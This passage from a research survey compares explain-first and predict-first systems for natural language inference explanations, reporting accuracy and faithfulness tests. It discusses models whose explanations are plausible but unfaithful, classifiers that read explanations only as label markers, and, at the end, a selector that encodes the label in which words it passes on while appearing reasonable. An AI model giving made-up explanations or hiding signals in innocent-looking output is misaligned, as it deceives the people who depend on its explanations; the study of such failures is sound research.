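The logarithm of summed exponentials works as a soft maximum, so entailment scores highly if its own explanation looks good or if the contradiction explanation looks bad. The neutral score depends only on the neutral explanation, because evidence against "neutral" doesn't indicate which of the other two labels is right.

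The Append version joins the three explanations into one text and has separate weights for each label:

score(label) = w_label · F(t_E, t_C, t_N joined)

This lets the processor compare the explanations in any way it can learn.

In each version, training raises the score of the correct label relative to the other two. The formulas above describe an explanation-only classifier. In the full system, the processor also receives the premise and hypothesis alongside each explanation, so F(t_E) becomes F(premise, hypothesis, t_E), and the other terms change in the same way. Kumar and Talukdar left Append out of the full system because the processor could then use only the premise and hypothesis and ignore the explanations.

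### A shortcut through the wording

The Independent processor can't ignore the explanations completely. If it did, its three inputs would be equivalent, so their scores would be equal and it would have no way to choose a label.

The processor can still predict well while using very little of each explanation. Suppose it learns to recognize from the wording that "A dog is an animal" is an entailment-type sentence. It can then judge from the premise and hypothesis alone whether one entails the other, and give a high score if it does. It can treat the other two explanations the same way, using each one only to identify which label to score. This processor would be as accurate as an ordinary classifier without ever checking whether a dog is an animal.

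To block this, Kumar and Talukdar added mismatched explanations to the training data. For an entailment pair, they drew two entailment explanations at random from other pairs and trained the processor to score the pair's own explanation above both. All three explanations have the same form, so the processor can't tell them apart by form alone. Kumar and Talukdar note that it could still learn other shortcuts.

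One such shortcut would be for the processor to reject any explanation that shares no content words with the pair, without evaluating its argument. This would work on most explanations drawn at random, because they are usually about something else, such as a bicycle race. But the explanations that NILE generates for the pair itself nearly always share words with it, so they would pass this check, and the label would again depend only on the premise and hypothesis.

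### Accuracy on SNLI and beyond

Kumar and Talukdar compared NILE with two baselines made from the same pretrained networks. The predict-first baseline is a RoBERTa classifier that receives only the premise and hypothesis. It chooses a label, then returns the explanation from NILE's generator for that label. The explain-first baseline is their reproduction of Camburu and colleagues' system, in which RoBERTa receives only a single generated explanation.

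They trained every system on SNLI and tested it on SNLI and on MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset with the same three labels. SNLI's premises are image captions, while MNLI's come from many kinds of speech and writing. People also graded the explanations for 100 pairs from each dataset.

| System | SNLI test accuracy | MNLI accuracy | Correct explanations, SNLI | Correct explanations, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
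| Predict-first baseline | 91.49% | 79.29% | 81.4 | 47.7 |
| Explain-first, reproduced | 86.22% | 56.11% | 71.2 | 22.7 |
| NILE, explanations only, Append | 88.11% | 61.33% | 78.0 | 43.3 |
| NILE, Independent | 90.73% | 72.91% | 82.4 | 45.7 |
| NILE, Aggregate | 90.91% | 72.94% | 81.4 | 45.7 |

The MNLI accuracies are for the "matched" development set, and those on the "mismatched" set are nearly the same. The counts of correct explanations are averages over five graders for SNLI and three for MNLI.

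NILE beat the explain-first baseline by about 4.5 points on SNLI and by nearly 17 on MNLI. Most of this advantage probably comes from giving the processor the premise and hypothesis. When the processor received only explanations, the Independent version scored 84.13% on SNLI and Aggregate scored 85.29%, both below the explain-first baseline. Only Append beat the baseline, at 88.11%. Writing three explanations instead of one therefore helped only when the processor could compare them side by side.

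NILE scored 0.6 to 0.8 points below the predict-first baseline on SNLI. This gap is small but unlikely to be due to the random seed, since accuracy on the development set varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs. On MNLI the gap grew to more than 6 points. The mismatched training examples explain some of the MNLI gap, because the Independent and Aggregate versions trained without them reached 74.84% and 75.73%.

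On MNLI, NILE produced twice as many correct explanations as the explain-first baseline, but slightly fewer than the predict-first baseline. Kumar and Talukdar's conclusion that NILE's explanations generalize better to new kinds of text is therefore true only in comparison with the explain-first baseline.

### The same sentences in either order

NILE and the predict-first baseline unsurprisingly got similar grades for their explanations. They choose from the same three sentences for each pair, so they output the same explanation whenever they agree on the label. For the dog and the toy, both would answer "entailment" and add "A dog is an animal." NILE's processor receives that sentence before scoring the labels, but the baseline's classifier never does, so deleting all three generators would leave the baseline's labels unchanged.

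The wording can't differ here, as it could between CAGE's two modes, so neither a reader nor a human grader can tell from such an answer which system produced it. Kumar and Talukdar therefore base their case for NILE on researchers' ability to change the explanations and see what happens to the label.

### Erasing and shuffling the explanations

They ran two tests of this kind on the SNLI development set. In the erasure test they removed either the explanations or the premise and hypothesis from the processor's input. In the shuffling test they kept the premise and hypothesis but replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label. For example, they might swap an entailment explanation about a dog for one about a swimmer.

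| Version | Full input | Explanations erased | Premise and hypothesis erased | Explanations shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no mismatched training | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Aggregate, no mismatched training | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| Append, no mismatched training | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Independent, full NILE | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| Aggregate, full NILE | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

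In the erasure test, accuracy falls to 33.8% in four of the five rows. The design guarantees this drop, because without explanations the Independent and Aggregate processors get the same input for every label, so their scores contain no information about which label is right. The drop is therefore not evidence that they rely heavily on the explanations. Append doesn't have this constraint, and it loses only half a point, which confirms that it hardly needed the explanations.

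With the premise and hypothesis erased, the versions without mismatched training did much better than full NILE. Kumar and Talukdar don't consider this a good sign, although it would be one by the standard of sufficiency, because explanations can correlate with a label even if the processor didn't rely on them when it had its full input.

Without mismatched training, the Independent processor still got 88.1% of labels right when the explanations were shuffled so that each was about some other pair. It was apparently using each explanation mainly as a marker of its label. After mismatched training, the same shuffling lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to what guessing would give.

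That fall is the main evidence that NILE's labels depend on its explanations, but it is weaker than it looks. The training examples taught the processor to give low scores to random explanations of the right form, and the shuffling test used the same kind of explanation. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that NILE behaves as expected here because they designed it to. The result shows that the training worked, but a processor that only checked for shared words would also pass the test, so we can't tell whether NILE's processor responds to the arguments in the explanations.

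A harder test would use explanations that are on topic but wrong. If someone replaced "A dog is an animal" with "A dog is an object", a processor that followed the argument should lower its score for entailment, while one that checked for shared words probably wouldn't. Kumar and Talukdar didn't run a test like this, though NILE makes it possible, unlike the predict-first baseline.

### LIREx: hiding the label from the generator

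Each NILE generator always writes in support of its own label, so at least two of the three explanations usually support a wrong label. Some of these explanations are absurd. For example, given a premise about a child touching a plane's propeller and a hypothesis about a child playing with a ball, the entailment generator wrote "A propeller is a type of ball."

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, saw such spurious explanations as a reason for NILE's loss of accuracy. They also pointed out that one label can have several good explanations. A man standing on his motorbike isn't sitting in a car, either because he is standing or because a motorbike isn't a car. Their system, LIREx, works in four steps:

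1. A network reads the pair together with one candidate label and marks the words in the hypothesis that seem relevant to that label. It repeats this for all three labels.
2. A single GPT-2 model reads the pair with the marked words, but not the label, and writes an explanation for each of the three markings.
3. A selector, which is an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, predicts the label from the pair and picks the explanation that belongs to its prediction.
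4. Another RoBERTa model reads the pair with the selected explanation and gives the final label.

Zhao and Vydiswaran's LIREx scored 91.87% on the SNLI test set, compared with 91.55% for the same kind of classifier without explanations, whereas NILE had scored slightly below its baseline. On MNLI, LIREx did about as well as its baseline, with 79.85% against 80.12% on the matched set and 79.79% against 79.73% on the mismatched one. The SNLI gain may not all be due to the explanations, because the final model was trained on the selector's probabilities instead of the correct labels, and training on probabilities can improve a classifier by itself.

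Along with this gain, LIREx brings back what NILE was built to avoid. Its selector predicts a label before an explanation is chosen, so the system predicts, explains, then predicts again. The three explanations also no longer reliably support three different labels. In one example, families are queuing for a ride at an amusement park and the hypothesis is that people are waiting to see a movie. All three LIREx explanations support "contradiction", including the one for entailment: "People waiting in line are not waiting to see a movie." Zhao and Vydiswaran welcome this because the explanations are sensible. But it means that the generator, or the network that marks the words, has already determined the answer, which is what Kumar and Talukdar objected to.

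LIREx's final label doesn't depend much on the explanation either. Removing the explanation from its final model lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. In a version that always trained on the selector's top choice, replacing that choice with one of the three explanations at random lowered SNLI accuracy only from 91.80% to 91.55%. With NILE's explanations in the same system, the random choice lowered it from 91.46% to 85.58%. Zhao and Vydiswaran take the comparison as evidence that NILE writes more spurious explanations. It also fits a simpler account, that each NILE explanation signals its own label, so a random one often signals the wrong label.

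### FLamE: bad arguments, useful wording

*FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) returned to the simpler design with a much larger generator and far less training data, only 16 examples per label. GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, wrote one explanation for each label, and a RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters classified the pair.

This classifier reads the pair with one explanation at a time and scores all three labels each time. It then chooses the label with the highest of the nine scores. An explanation written for one label can therefore lead it to choose another. For example, a weak explanation for "entailment" could be a reason to choose "contradiction". The classifier was trained to give the correct label whichever explanation it received.

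Zhou and colleagues also ran an explain-first version, in which GPT-3 wrote a single explanation without a label. Like Kumar and Talukdar, they worried that this "shifts the burden of classification to the explainer". On e-SNLI, a comparable classifier without explanations scored 78.3%. The explain-first version lowered this to 73.3%, while the version with one explanation per label raised it to 84.3%. The 11-point difference between the two versions can't be attributed to a single change, because the better one gave GPT-3 a label to justify and also gave the classifier three texts instead of one.

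The advantage didn't hold everywhere. On e-HANS, a dataset built from sentence templates to catch models that rely on superficial cues, one explanation per label beat the alternative by 2.9 points with the largest GPT-3 model but trailed it by 6.4 with a smaller one. GPT-3 reached 85.7% on e-HANS, well above both methods, when Zhou and colleagues showed it examples without explanations.

The explanations were mostly illogical. The team graded the explanations for 20 e-SNLI pairs and found that only 45% of those written for the correct label actually supported it. But 95% used wording typical of their label, such as "implies" for entailment. To test whether this wording drove the predictions, the team replaced nouns and verbs in the most influential explanation with random ones, so that "The man is smiling, not frowning" might become "The sailor is creating, not working". This changed only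 4.5% of predictions. Swapping in explanations from other pairs with the same label, much as Kumar and Talukdar had done, changed 7.5%.

So FLamE behaves like NILE without the mismatched examples. Its training may even encourage this, since the classifier must predict the right label while two of its input explanations support wrong ones, which could teach it not to rely on any explanation's content. Using one explanation per label raised accuracy here, but the arguments in those explanations contributed little to the gain.

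### The design with other tasks and newer models

In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) applied the design to multiple-choice questions. A language model with 20 billion parameters wrote an explanation for each option, and a small T5 model scored the options. They chose this design because a generator that writes only one explanation has to make an "early decision" about the answer. Instead of using NILE's mismatched examples, they hid the explanation or replaced 30% of its words during training, and trained the T5 model to be less confident in those cases.

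PINTO scored 61.67% on CommonsenseQA, three points above a T5 model without explanations (58.68%). NILE, which Wang and colleagues retrained for the comparison, scored 57.60%, again slightly below a model that didn't explain. When they gave PINTO explanations written for an unrelated question, its accuracy fell by only 2.62 points, compared with 0.88 points for the same system without the special training.

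Wang and colleagues assumed that it would be hard for a language model to produce accurate knowledge in support of a wrong option, which would make the right explanation stand out. Newer models seem to produce an explanation for almost any label. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, asked four Llama and Qwen models to explain each of the three inference labels for 500 pairs, and told them to skip any label they couldn't reasonably justify. Three explained all three labels for essentially every pair, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87 labels per pair, compared with 1.76 for human experts.

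The models then rated how well each explanation supported its label, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest Llama model's average rating was 0.85 when it was given one explanation at a time, but 0.65 when it was given all of its explanations for a pair together. The other three models also gave lower ratings when given the explanations together. NILE's Independent processor processes explanations one at a time, while Append processes them together. This may be part of the reason Append was the most accurate version when the processor received only explanations.

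## The case for predicting first

Kumar and Talukdar built NILE because they thought a generator has to determine a label before it can produce an explanation supporting it. A simpler design makes this order explicit by having a classifier predict the label first, then giving that label to the generator to explain.

### Explaining a decision that already exists

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith argue that an explanation should depend on the label as well as the input. Their example is OntoNotes, a collection of texts annotated with, among other things, the sense of each word and which phrases refer to the same thing. A network that writes explanations from the text alone would produce the same explanation for a question about word senses as for one about reference. A network trained only on e-SNLI avoids this problem because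 it has only one task, but it still has to work out the label by itself, and its training never rewards it directly for a correct label.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe how such a hidden decision can mislead a reader. They discuss systems in which one network highlights words in the input and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first network has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It has also learned from human annotators, who would never highlight "Iran" as a reason, so it highlights "disappointed" and the second network predicts a negative label. The label was predicted from "disappointed", but the decision came from "Iran", which the reader never sees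 highlighted.

They propose that a classifier should first label the full text, and a selector should then pick words for which the same classifier gives the same label. The highlights can't reduce accuracy because the label is already fixed, and a reader can treat them as evidence for that label. However, checking that the labels match would not catch the problem with the film review. The word "disappointed" passes if it is enough for a negative label, even if the classifier relied on "Iran" when labeling the full text. The predict-first systems below write sentences and lack even this check.

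Knowing the label seems to help a system find evidence, provided the label is right. In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) trained a model to label texts and mark the words that support the label. They scored the marked words with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes missed and wrongly marked words. On film reviews, giving the extractor the predicted label raised its score from 45.4 to 46.3. On propaganda detection, where the predictions were much less reliable, the predicted label lowered the score from 41.5 to 41.2, while the correct label raised it to 45.0.

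Jang and Lukasiewicz also question whether people explain first, citing evidence from Soon and colleagues (2008) that the brain begins preparing an action well before the person is aware of deciding to take it. But participants in that experiment freely chose which button to press, which is a very different task from judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### What explanations cost

Labels are quick to collect. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), crowd workers typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on each example and earned up to 50 cents for every ten. *LEAN-LIFE* (2020), which describes a tool for annotating text, reports that giving a label and an explanation took twice as long as giving a label alone. People may also be unable to properly explain a label they can give correctly, as *A survey on improving NLP models with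 human explanations* (2022) points out.

An explanation can also be worth more than a label, which can justify its higher price. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to explain, for example, why a sentence suggests that two people are married. One explanation was that the phrase "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. A program turned each explanation into a rule and used the rules to label thousands of unlabelled sentences, and a classifier learned from those labels. With 30 explanations, the classifier reached an F1 of 50.1, while an ordinary classifier reached 41.8 with 3,000 labels and 55.0 with 10,000. This method works when an explanation states a reusable rule, which "A land rover is a vehicle" mostly doesn't.

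Language models have since made explanations much cheaper. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, asked models to estimate how 100 people would divide their votes among the three inference labels. Without labels or explanations to work from, GPT-4o's estimates had an average error of 0.265, measured as a distance between distributions. The error fell to 0.187 with a few human labels and human explanations, and to 0.192 when GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the same labels. When GPT-4o wrote one explanation for every label and received no human labels, the error was 0.252. Human labels were still valuable, but GPT-4o's explanations could replace human ones with little loss of accuracy. A team building an explain-first system today could probably generate its training explanations from existing labels, which weakens the cost argument considerably.

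### WT5: the label and explanation in one string

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5 to explain its labels without changing its architecture or loss function. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and appended the explanation to the label that the model had to produce. For a film review with a complaint about terrible acting, the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target is just "negative".

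The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier system. Narang and colleagues also showed crowd workers 100 inputs from each dataset, with the predicted labels and explanations, and asked whether each explanation supported its label. A majority of the five raters approved 90% of the model's e-SNLI explanations but only 78% of the human-written ones. On CoS-E, they approved 30% of the model's and 16% of the human-written ones, which is consistent with the poor quality of that dataset.

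These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and Narang and colleagues admit that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". They compare it to people, whose explanations of their own judgements aren't guaranteed to be faithful either.

They also tested how many explanations the model needs by keeping all the training labels but reducing the number of explanations to as few as 100. Accuracy on e-SNLI stayed roughly constant, and the generated explanations still had a higher BLEU score than those of the best earlier system. On CoS-E, neither accuracy nor BLEU fell noticeably.

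### Jang and Lukasiewicz's comparison

Jang and Lukasiewicz argue that predicting first lets the classifier learn from more data. Suppose *n* training examples have both a label and an explanation, and a much larger number, *m*, have only a label. Explaining first splits the joint probability into p(e | x) × p(y | x, e). Both factors contain the explanation *e*, so both networks can learn from only *n* examples. Predicting first splits it into p(y | x) × p(e | x, y), where only the second factor contains *e*, so the classifier can learn from all *m* + *n* examples and the explainer from *n*. Pruthi and colleagues had made the same argument for highlighted evidence.

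To test it, Jang and Lukasiewicz trained all three designs with T5-base (about 220 million parameters) and varied the share of explanations available. They also trained a second explain-first system, whose classifier learned from generated explanations instead of human ones. The table shows label accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset and share of explanations | Explain-first, trained on human explanations | Explain-first, trained on generated explanations | Joint | Predict-first |
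|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 10% | 83.87% | 90.16% | 87.65% | 90.81% |
| e-SNLI, 30% | 87.12% | 90.21% | 89.14% | 90.81% |
| e-SNLI, 100% | 89.22% | 90.34% | 90.91% | 90.81% |
| CoS-E, three options, 100% | 55.96% | 65.13% | 64.11% | 65.05% |
| CoS-E, five options, 30% | 43.68% | 55.31% | 50.10% | 57.74% |
| CoS-E, five options, 100% | 46.93% | 55.94% | 53.43% | 57.74% |

The e-SNLI figures are for the test set and the CoS-E figures for the development set.

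With 10% of the e-SNLI explanations, predict-first scores almost seven points higher than the ordinary explain-first system and about three points higher than the joint model. With all the explanations, it leads explain-first by only 1.6 points and is level with the joint model. The gaps are larger on CoS-E, which has far less training data.

The joint model's poorer results on e-SNLI are avoidable. Jang and Lukasiewicz assume that a joint model can't learn from examples without explanations, so when only 10% of examples had explanations, theirs had about 55,000 training pairs while the predict-first classifier had about 549,000. But WT5 writes the label first, so a label-only example can still train it on p(y | x), just as it would train a separate classifier. Narang and colleagues had already done this, with little or no loss of accuracy. The three-point gap therefore mostly comes from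 discarding nine-tenths of the labels, which a joint model doesn't have to do.

### Exposure bias

Even when every training example has an explanation, the ordinary explain-first system performs worse than the others. Jang and Lukasiewicz attribute this partly to exposure bias. A text generator normally learns to predict each word of a human-written sentence from the words before it, but when it runs, it has to continue from its own words. An early mistake therefore puts it in a situation its training never covered.

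In an explain-first system, the mismatch also affects the classifier. During training, the classifier might receive "A land rover is a vehicle", written by someone who knew the label. At test time, it might receive a generated explanation such as "A land rover is a river". Because its training explanations were nearly always right, the classifier relies on the ones it receives at test time, which are often wrong.

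The rows with 100% of the explanations isolate this effect because the two explain-first systems use the same labels and explainer, and differ only in whether the classifier trained on human or generated explanations. Switching to generated ones raised accuracy by 1.1 points on e-SNLI and by about nine points on both versions of CoS-E. This closed most of the gap with predict-first, and all of it on three-option CoS-E. The e-SNLI gain was larger with 10% of the explanations, from 83.87% to 90.16%, but there the classifier also had ten times as many labels.

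The remaining predict-first advantage is small. It is 1.8 points on five-option CoS-E, where the development set has 1,221 questions and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. On the e-SNLI test set it is about half a point. Jang and Lukasiewicz still call predict-first more efficient, because generating explanations for the e-SNLI training set took them over four hours on one graphics card, though that isn't much extra time. Rajani and colleagues had already trained CAGE's classifier on generated explanations, so the weaker explain-first system isn't the best available example of explaining first.

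On five-option CoS-E, the classifier trained on human explanations reached only 46.93%, even though it also received the question and the options, which were enough for the predict-first classifier to reach 57.74%. The explanations therefore hurt more than they helped. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith trained a similar T5 system whose classifier received the explanation and the options but not the question, and it scored 45.45%. On e-SNLI, the two systems scored 89.22% and 89.11%. Training on human explanations seems to have taught Jang and Lukasiewicz's classifier to rely so heavily on the explanation that having the input as well barely helped.

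Training on generated explanations could fix this in two ways. The classifier could learn to tell good explanations from bad ones, or it could learn to ignore them and work from the input. Ignoring them would also make it about as accurate as a predict-first classifier. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose only from 90.16% to 90.34% as the explainer's training data grew tenfold, which is what one would expect if the classifier made little use of the explanations, but accuracy alone can't show whether it did.

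Predict-first systems still have some exposure bias, although Jang and Lukasiewicz describe them as free of it. The explainer learns from human-written sentences and correct labels, but at test time it has to continue from its own words and explain labels that are sometimes wrong. The resulting errors appear in the explanation, so they don't affect label accuracy.

### An accuracy that owes nothing to the explanations

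The predict-first accuracy is 90.81% in all three e-SNLI rows. The predict-first classifier never received an explanation in training or at test time, so it is an ordinary T5 classifier. Deleting the explainer would change none of its labels, as with the predict-first baseline for NILE.

Predicting first helps anyone who mainly needs correct labels, because a bad explanation can't make a correct label wrong. But the accuracy results show only that T5-base did no better with generated explanations than without them. They don't show that predict-first explanations are good, let alone faithful. The exact figures also depend on training details. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's plain T5-base classifier scored 61.75% on five-option CoS-E, four points above Jang and Lukasiewicz's. That difference is larger than the one between predict-first and the better explain-first system.

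A joint model has only part of this protection, because learning to explain also changes the weights that produce its labels. In Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's experiments, a joint T5-base scored 55.61% on five-option CoS-E, about six points below the plain classifier. On e-SNLI, which has a much larger training set, the difference was only 0.14 points.

Learning to explain can also help. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate the quality of conversations. Training on explanations as well as ratings improved its predictions for all 18 combinations of dataset and rating scale. Real explanations worked best, but random words drawn from the same vocabulary also gave better results than ratings alone. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text works partly by preventing overfitting. So a model trained on explanations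 may predict better without having learned much from their arguments.

*Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations* (Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues, 2021) compares labels and explanations more directly. In its results, label accuracy was a poor guide even to whether the explanations were plausible. The models were versions of T5 trained to write the label first, using e-SNLI and up to 50 explanations for a new task. One task was WinoGrande, where the model has to choose which of two names or nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The version with the most accurate labels, at 60.2%, had received no WinoGrande explanations, and people gave its explanations an average score of 8.7 out of 100. Another version got only 56.0% of the labels right, but its explanations scored 44.1. The explanation scores are rough because they cover only correctly labelled items from a sample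 of 100, but a gap of 35 points is hard to dismiss.

Jang and Lukasiewicz also point out that a predict-first explainer can generate an explanation for any label. In one example, the premise is that a person in a purple shirt is painting an image of a woman on a wall, and the hypothesis is that a woman paints a portrait of a person. The classifier wrongly predicted "entailment", and the explainer generated "A portrait is an image." Given the correct label, "neutral", the explainer generated "Not all images are a portrait." They conclude that in such cases the error comes more from the classifier than from the explainer. Knowing this could help a developer decide what to fix.

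The same flexibility shows that such an explanation can reveal little about the classifier. Like the decoder in Camburu and colleagues' predict-first model, the explainer gets no information about how the classifier reached the label. If one classifier chose "entailment" because it recognized that portraits are images, and another because both sentences mention painting, the explainer would write the same sentence for both, as it would if the label had been chosen at random.

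An explainer could instead learn from the behaviour of the model it explains. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained language models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's output would change if part of its input were removed, and what the new output would be, then compared these predictions with the actual results. These explanations also come after the output, but the training rewards the explainer for being right about the model. Human-written explanations like those in e-SNLI can't provide that kind of training.

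## Does the label depend on the explanation written before it?

Researchers sometimes call explain-first systems "faithful by construction", because they compute the label from an explanation that already exists.

Explaining before predicting guarantees only that the label comes from the explanation's text, and only if the classifier can't see the input. People who rely on an explanation usually also assume that a different explanation could have led to a different label, and that the label follows from what the explanation means rather than from a template or a telltale word. They also expect the explanation to show what in the input made the system write it.

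The phrase can apply whether a system explains first or predicts first. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for their own predict-first design for highlighting words. It fits because the system carries out its steps in the stated order, which an explain-first system can also do.

### The cost of hiding the input

Hiding the input from the classifier works well only if the explanation contains enough information to predict the label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith tested this in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* with two T5-base classifiers. One received the input and the explanation, while the other received only the explanation (plus the answer options for CoS-E). Both used human explanations throughout, so a poor explanation generator couldn't affect the result.

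| Dataset | Explanation only | Explanation and input | Gain from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | 1.05 |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.84% | 90.42% | 5.58 |
| CoS-E, five options | 68.63% | 80.84% | 12.21 |

Giving the classifier the input as well as the explanation adds little accuracy on e-SNLI, whose annotators were instructed to write self-contained explanations. On five-option CoS-E it adds 12.21 points, so the explanations there leave out a lot that the classifier needs. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith conclude that explanation-only systems are poorly suited to such tasks. Their conclusion concerns accuracy, but a classifier that sees only the explanation must still base its label on it, even when the explanation is incomplete.

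A developer can supply the missing information by giving the classifier the input as well, but then has to check that it still uses the explanation. In the same experiments, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith measured how much explanations improved accuracy over a classifier that received only the input. On five-option CoS-E, human explanations raised accuracy by 19.09 points, to 80.84%, while those from an explain-first generator lowered it by 12.77 points, to about 49%. The same classifier answered the same questions in both cases, so its labels clearly depended on the explanations. It seems to have relied on them too heavily, like Jang and Lukasiewicz's classifier trained on human explanations.

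### When the classifier ignores the text

Other classifiers don't use the explanation at all. In *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, Latcinnik and Berant (2020) built a system in which a generator reads a CommonsenseQA question and writes a few words. A classifier then reads the question, those words and each answer option. Latcinnik and Berant trained both networks only to get the final answer right, without using human explanations.

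In the simplest version, the classifier got 70.0% of the answers right, and its accuracy was the same when Latcinnik and Berant blanked out the generated words at test time. The words were meaningless, and the classifier had learned to answer without using them.

They then added a second, much weaker classifier during training. It only compares the generated words with each option and never receives the question, so it pushed the generator towards useful words. The main classifier came to depend on these words too. In the most accurate version, blanking them out lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 60.7%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the classifier never received blanks in training, but that was also true of the version whose accuracy did not drop.

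Both versions generate text before the label and give the main classifier the same kinds of input, but only one uses the text. Training therefore partly determines whether the label depends on the explanation, so a diagram of the system cannot show whether it does.

The useful words affected the label because they were a list of guesses at the answer, not really reasons for it. For the question "what would use a musical instrument?", the generator wrote "band concert orchestra music show", and the correct answer was "orchestra".

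Wang and colleagues trained PINTO to depend on its explanations, and they point out that with such dependence, people could correct a wrong answer by supplying a better explanation. But PINTO lost less than three points of accuracy when it received explanations for unrelated questions, so many corrections would probably have no effect.

### Recovering the label from the explanation

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith also tested how well generated explanations indicate the correct label. They took the explanation-only classifier they had trained on human explanations and gave it explanations from a joint model and from an explain-first generator that had never received labels.

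Jang and Lukasiewicz repeated the test and added a predict-first system. They also changed the method slightly by training a new classifier on each system's own explanations. The CoS-E figures below are for the five-option version.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI, original test | e-SNLI, repeat | CoS-E, original test | CoS-E, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.67% | 97.90% | 68.63% | 69.12% |
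| Explain-first | 89.11% | 88.27% | 45.45% | 36.15% |
| Joint | 90.52% | 89.74% | 53.15% | 52.01% |
| Predict-first | not tested | 89.94% | not tested | 57.99% |

In both experiments, the explanations from the explain-first models were the least useful for predicting the correct label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith take this as evidence that a generator needs to learn from labels to write good explanations. The size of the gap fits their view, since it is small on e-SNLI, where a generator has many examples from which to learn what goes with each of only three labels, and large on the much smaller CoS-E.

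A high score doesn't show that an explanation reveals how the system chose its label. The test compares the classifier's guess with the correct label, so the score depends on how often the system was right and how clearly the explanation indicates the system's answer. Jang and Lukasiewicz's predict-first system got 57.74% of the five-option CoS-E labels right. If each explanation had only been "the answer is" followed by the system's label, the classifier could have scored 57.74% by copying. The system's actual explanations scored 57.99%. In the original test, the joint model got 55.61% of the labels right and its explanations scored 53.15%.

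The explain-first score of 45.45% is the accuracy of the whole explain-first system, because that system consists of the same generator and classifier. So the test mostly shows again that systems trained on labels predict them better. An explanation written with access to the label can leak it, a problem that Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score is meant to correct. Jang and Lukasiewicz themselves warn that giving the generator the label increases the risk of "forged explanations".

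### Two tests of a joint model

After finding these weaknesses in explain-first systems, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith turned to joint models. A joint model produces its explanation after its label, so the explanation can't affect the label. They asked instead whether related processes inside the network produce the two outputs.

Their first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the input word vectors. If the labels failed while the explanations stayed good, or the other way round, the two outputs couldn't be closely linked. On three-option CoS-E, both held up to a noise variance of 15 and had broken down by 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a sensible explanation. At 20 it produced fragments of the question, followed by "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on the other two datasets were similar.

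This is fairly weak evidence of a link. At 20 the model could hardly write, and a network trained on two unrelated tasks might also fail at both once its input became unreadable.

The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input words matter for the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith measured a word's importance by its gradient, which indicates how much a tiny change in the word's vector would change the model's score for an output. They hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the words and retrained the model. On all three datasets, hiding the words that mattered for the label hurt the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that mattered for the explanation also did extra damage to label accuracy.

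The label and explanation therefore draw on overlapping words. But two completely separate networks might show the same overlap. Given an adult who "holds a stick" and a hypothesis that the adult is "empty-handed", any network needs those words to predict the label correctly or explain it well.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith therefore call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An explanation with no connection to the label should fail the tests, but one that mentions the right words and misstates their role could pass. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that a generator may score well on label-explanation association just by writing a different explanation when given a different label, even if its original explanation was unfaithful. The tests also can't rank the two orders, because Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith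 didn't apply them to the explain-first system.

### Codes hidden in selected words

Researchers have also used "faithful by construction" to describe systems that select words from the input and predict the label from those words alone. These work like explanation-only systems, except that the selector can only copy words. Its choice of words can still give the predictor information beyond the evidence those words contain.

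*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way for a selector to encode the label in the words it passes to a second classifier. The selector first classifies the whole film review, then passes on the first word if the review is positive and the first two if it is negative. The second classifier only has to count the words. It can be as accurate as a classifier that reads the whole review, although it sees only the selected words and they don't explain the label. A subtler selector could choose a label and then pass on the three words that best suit it, and people would find that selection reasonable.

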